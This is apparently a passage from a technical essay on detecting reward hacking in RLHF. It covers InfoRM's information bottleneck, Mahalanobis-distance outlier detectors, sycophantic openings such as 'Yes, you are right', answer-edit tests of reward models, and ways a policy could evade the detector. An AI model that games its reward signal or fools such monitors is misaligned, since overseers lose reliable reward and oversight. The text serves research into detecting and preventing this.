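The nearest existing case of novelty measured in reward-relevant variables comes from another compressed reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a representation S of the prompt and answers X to predict the choice Y, and charge it for any other information it holds:

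$$\max\ I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

I stands for mutual information, and β sets the price of information that doesn't help predict the choice. This is called an information bottleneck.

In a simulation, a large reward model stood in for the people, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs. With a standard reward model, the policy's score from that model kept rising while its score from the large model fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

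Miao and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to identify hacked answers from real RLHF runs. Its instructions listed excessive caution, straying from the user's request, and long, meaningless repetition as common symptoms. Most of the answers it flagged lay far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's representation. To track this during training, the researchers grouped the policy's answers into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer of the starting model, and added up the distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run with a standard reward model on helpfulness data, this sum jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower in a run with InfoRM.

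A later version, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's answers. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution in the representation, the squared distance has a known distribution. The method flags an answer when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time, and reports the share of flagged answers as a measure of hacking. The main analysis covered four language models and three datasets, and an extended analysis covered fifteen datasets. Answers that GPT-4 judged to be hacked had much larger distances than the policy's other answers.

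The same approach doesn't work with every reward model. Miao and colleagues found only a weak relation between outliers and hacked answers in reward models without the bottleneck. That supports measuring novelty in reward-relevant variables, though "relevant" here means useful for predicting people's choices.

A detector can miss a small change even in a compressed representation. InfoRM's recommended representation has 128 numbers. For ordinary answers, the squared distance averages 128, and a threshold of about 168 gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If hacking shifts answers by three standard deviations along one direction, the average rises only to 137, and the detector flags about 4% of them. A detector that monitored only that direction, with the same false-alarm rate, would flag about 66%, so knowing which variables matter is useful even after compression.

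Miao and colleagues also subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during RLHF. When GPT-4 compared responses to harmlessness prompts, a Llama 2 model trained this way won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% against one trained with InfoRM alone. Tien and colleagues' penalty made their robots perform worse, but it relied on a classifier, which can give arbitrary outputs in unfamiliar states. The Mahalanobis distance always grows as the representation moves away from the average, which may make it harder to exploit. A policy could still defeat it by writing strange text that the encoder maps near the average.

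### When outliers and hacks come apart

An outlier may be a better answer, not a hacked one. The distance measures how far an answer is from those of the starting model, and RLHF is supposed to improve on that model. Miao and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, answers without signs of hacking stayed close to the starting model's answers, but a policy that improved more might move further away. A person therefore needs to read at least a sample of the flagged answers before anyone uses their number to measure hacking.

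Conversely, a hack can consist of answers that each look familiar. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the starting model already tended to begin with "Yes, you are right." Suppose it did so in 80% of answers, and RLHF raised this to 100%. Scoring answers individually would miss the change because no single answer would look unusual. A test on a batch of 20 answers would catch it, because at the old rate all 20 would begin with the phrase only 1.2% of the time.

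The bottleneck can also keep the correlate and discard the cause. Suppose people choose the better answer 75% of the time and the answer with a flattering phrase 80% of the time. Suppose also that, given the choice, the phrase is independent of quality. The table gives the value of InfoRM's objective, in bits, for each set of features the representation might keep.

| Features kept | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
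|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Quality only | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Phrase only | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The best representation keeps both features at the lower compression penalty but only the phrase at the higher one, because the phrase is the better predictor. If people's choices followed quality perfectly, quality alone would give the highest value at either penalty, and keeping the phrase would only add to the penalty. Compression therefore removes a correlate when the labels are clean, but with noisy labels it can remove the quality of the answer instead. An outlier score computed from the resulting representation would respond to unusual flattery but not to bad answers.

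### Editing answers to test a reward model

Solutions to math problems can be used to test directly whether a reward model responds to the cause of reward, because one can change the final answer and leave the rest of the solution alone. Yang and colleagues took 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions from each of seven datasets, replaced right answers with wrong ones and vice versa, and recorded how often the score moved in the expected direction.

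| Reward model | Right answer made wrong: score fell | Wrong answer made right: score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

Either edit makes the final answer disagree with the working above it. A reward model that only penalized this mismatch would lower the score for both edits, so that penalty alone can't explain CausalRM's results.

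InfoRM's low figures suggest that its representation often held little information about the final answer. If so, a novelty score based on that representation would be unlikely to detect when answers became wrong. In the same study, RLHF with InfoRM reduced the share of problems solved from 66.9% to 48.0% on the familiar sources, while the predicted reward diverged sharply from the true score. Many of the answers broke off early or omitted the required box around the final result. Yang and colleagues used the settings recommended for InfoRM, including a β of 0.1, and a lower value might have kept more information about the answer. They didn't report whether InfoRM's outlier score would have flagged the incomplete solutions.

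Similar edits can test a detector for a reward model. A builder could take answers that weren't used to fit the reward model and make several copies of each: one with padding, one that opens by agreeing with the user, and one with a factual error. The reward should fall for the error and should not rise for the padding or the agreement. If it rises with padding, the builder should add length to the watch list and can check whether the novelty score changes when the policy's answers grow longer without getting better. The edits need care because padding can make an answer worse as well as longer, and a reward model that lowers its score for that reason is working correctly.
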